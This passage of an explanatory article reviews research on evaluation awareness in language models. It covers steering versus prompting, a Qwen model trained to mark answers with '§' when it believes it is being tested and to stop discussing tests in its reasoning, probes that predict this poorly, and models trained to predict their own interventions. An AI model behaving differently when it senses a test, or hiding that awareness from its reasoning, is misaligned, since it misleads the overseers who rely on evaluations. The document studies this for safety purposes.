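| All other internal changes | 39–47% |

About half of the drop therefore came from the overlap with refusal. The last row includes most of any effect of unspoken awareness, but it also includes the effects of everything else the intervention disturbed. The experiment therefore doesn't show that awareness by itself makes this model refuse. The shares also depend on how well $\hat{r}$ captures refusal. With a direction from a single layer, the estimates for the middle row were 35% and 55%.

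These percentages can't be applied to Sonnet 4.5, a different model that Anthropic steered in a different way, but they do show that the objection is more than a theoretical possibility. Anthropic later included a similar experiment in its system card for Claude Opus 4.5. In June 2026, it reported that Claude Sonnet 5 mentioned tests significantly more than earlier models, but that this had so far shown "only modest behavioral effects".

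### Prompt wording against steering

Donnelly and colleagues compared the two kinds of intervention on one model. They needed a sign of test awareness that doesn't depend on the model's remarks about tests, so they trained Qwen3.5-27B on about 164,000 invented documents describing a family of models, called X100, that write the symbol § in an answer whenever they believe they are in an evaluation. They then trained the model to stop discussing tests and the symbol in its reasoning.

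They then tried to change how often the symbol appeared by adding a statement to the system prompt or by steering along the average difference between activations on pairs of prompts such as "You are talking to a real user" and "You are talking to an AI evaluator". In every condition, they told the model in the prompt that it was an X100. The table gives the percentage of answers with the symbol.

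| Prompts | No change | Told: evaluation | Told: not an evaluation | Told: deployment | Steered to evaluation | Steered to deployment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests (HarmBench) | 5.0 | 94.3 | 0.0 | 3.3 | 40.8 | 0.2 |
| Reasoning puzzles (BBH) | 63.2 | 83.3 | 0.9 | 61.0 | 62.6 | 37.9 |
| Exam questions (MMLU) | 99.7 | 99.9 | 0.1 | 98.3 | 99.9 | 90.6 |
| Real conversations (WildChat) | 14.8 | 62.1 | 0.2 | 7.6 | 37.5 | 0.9 |

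Whether prompting or steering works better depends on the wording of the prompt. Donnelly and colleagues conclude that prompts work better, which is true of the statements that mention evaluation. But telling the model that it was in deployment had much less effect than telling it that it was not in an evaluation, and steering towards deployment worked better than the deployment statement on all 14 sets of prompts in the comparison. The researchers point out that deployment and evaluation do not exclude each other, so the model could treat the statement as true and still classify an exam question as a test.

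The training also gave prompts an advantage. The documents had taught the model a rule about evaluations, and a prompt that declares an evaluation states the rule's condition almost word for word. The model may therefore have followed the rule without any change in whether it recognised a test. The researchers also made the steering only as strong as they could without harming performance.

Donnelly and colleagues used the same model to test several tools that read activations. They used the tools to predict, before the symbol appeared, which answers would contain it. Over four sets of prompts, the best linear probe, a simple direction in the activations, had a median AUROC of 0.66. The best activation oracle had a median of 0.63, and a method that translates activations into likely words had 0.72. These medians are above chance, but each of the three methods was close to chance on at least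 one set of prompts.

The direction they used for steering had a median score of 0.485, slightly worse than guessing, when read just before the model began to reason. Yet adding it to the activations raised how often the symbol appeared on harmful requests from 5% to 41%.

Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, found a similar gap using directions made from the same kind of prompt pairs. In six open-weight models, the directions distinguished test questions from real conversations fairly well, with an AUROC above 0.7 at the best layer, but hardly predicted which test questions would lead a model to mention being tested, with correlations below 0.19. Yet in the models the researchers steered, adding the direction could make such remarks more common, raising the average score by 0.2 to 1.5 points on a scale from 0 to 3. The correlations may be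 weak partly because the remarks were rare, with at least 93.9% of responses scoring zero.

So steering along a direction can change a behaviour even if the direction predicts that behaviour poorly. CHIVE's negative result for reading activations is therefore no reason to expect steering or patching to fail. But successful steering is not good evidence that the direction explains the model's ordinary behaviour. If activations along the direction rarely differ between prompts that produce the symbol and prompts that don't, something else must account for most of the difference in output.

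### Training models to predict the result of an intervention

Each of these experiments takes many runs, and a model that could predict their results would make most of those runs unnecessary. Li, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained models to predict the results of both kinds of intervention on Qwen3-8B in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*.

In the experiment on internal activations, Qwen3-8B completed sentences such as "Paris is the capital of" after the researchers copied in activations from sentences such as "Rome is the capital of". A second model, the explainer, received the sentence, the copied activation and its location, and had to predict whether the completion would change and what it would be. In the experiment on prompts, Qwen3-8B answered multiple-choice questions that ended with a hint such as "Hint: B", and the explainer had to predict what Qwen3-8B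 would answer without the hint.

The explainer was either another copy of Qwen3-8B or Llama-3.1-8B, a model from a different family. The table shows the percentage of predictions that were fully correct and, in brackets, the F1 score (maximum 100) for predicting only whether the output changes.

| Explainer | Activation patching | Removing the hint |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, trained | 64.0 (80.2) | 83.4 (87.0) |
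| Llama-3.1-8B, trained | 54.1 (73.9) | 58.1 (70.5) |
| Qwen3-8B, untrained | 5.0 (24.4) | 8.9 (44.4) |

A multiple-choice question has only a few possible answers, so the higher scores for hints do not show that input interventions are easier to predict in general. Within each task, Qwen predicts itself better than Llama predicts Qwen. Li and colleagues interpret this as privileged access, meaning that a model can use information about its own workings that other models lack.

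In the patching task, the copy of Qwen may do better simply because the explainer has to interpret a vector from inside Qwen, and the copy already uses vectors in that format. Li and colleagues found support for this in another task, describing what features represent, where explainers with activations similar to the target's did better. The hint task involves no vectors, so the larger gap there needs another explanation. The copy of Qwen may work out the answer to the question without the hint, and usually arrive at the same answer as the original. That would be an advantage of having nearly the same weights, but it wouldn't require the model to have any information about what caused its first answer.

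Karvonen and colleagues found no privileged access when they tested for it with CHIVE's claims. They trained Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B on the same 23,944 claims about Qwen, then repeated this with claims about Llama. Neither model predicted its own behaviour better than the other model did. Li and colleagues used the same pair of models, and Karvonen and colleagues are uncertain why the results differ. An earlier study of hints, with a different pair, also found no privileged access. Karvonen and colleagues suggest that the advantage may be fragile, or that it appears only after a model has learned the target's general habits, which takes more data when the behaviours are so varied. The results would also fit the idea that a model simply answers the question again, because it can't internally generate 30 long responses to an edited prompt before answering yes or no.

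Training on CHIVE's claims still helped Qwen3-8B and the much larger Qwen3.5-397B, which then predicted the effects of new edits about as well as Claude Opus 4.8 did from the conversation. They also got better at judging whether a hint had changed their answer, although no training example was designed to teach this. Before training, Qwen3-8B labelled nearly every hint as having mattered. When users had stated an opinion about a moral conflict, the trained model identified 82% of the cases in which the opinion had changed its verdict, with false alarms in 9% of the others. For hints in exam questions, it identified 83%, but with false alarms in 53% of the others.

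Training a model to explain itself also changes the model, so training answers that correctly described its original behaviour may be wrong by the end. *Introspective Coupling* (2026) tested how much this matters for Qwen3-8B and exam hints by updating the answers at every training step and making a chosen share of them wrong. When at least 70% of the answers agreed with the model's current behaviour, its explanations matched that behaviour better than its original behaviour. At 60% or less, the explanations matched neither. Karvonen and colleagues instead added a penalty that kept their model's behaviour almost unchanged during training, but its predictions did not improve.

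Naming a cause that nobody has thought of is more useful than answering yes or no about a proposed edit. Karvonen and colleagues also trained the two Qwen models to name such causes, using the reports from CHIVE's investigations. They gave the explanations to other models and asked them to predict the effects of edits. The explanations helped weak models but made strong ones less accurate, because they contained specific and confident predictions that were often wrong.
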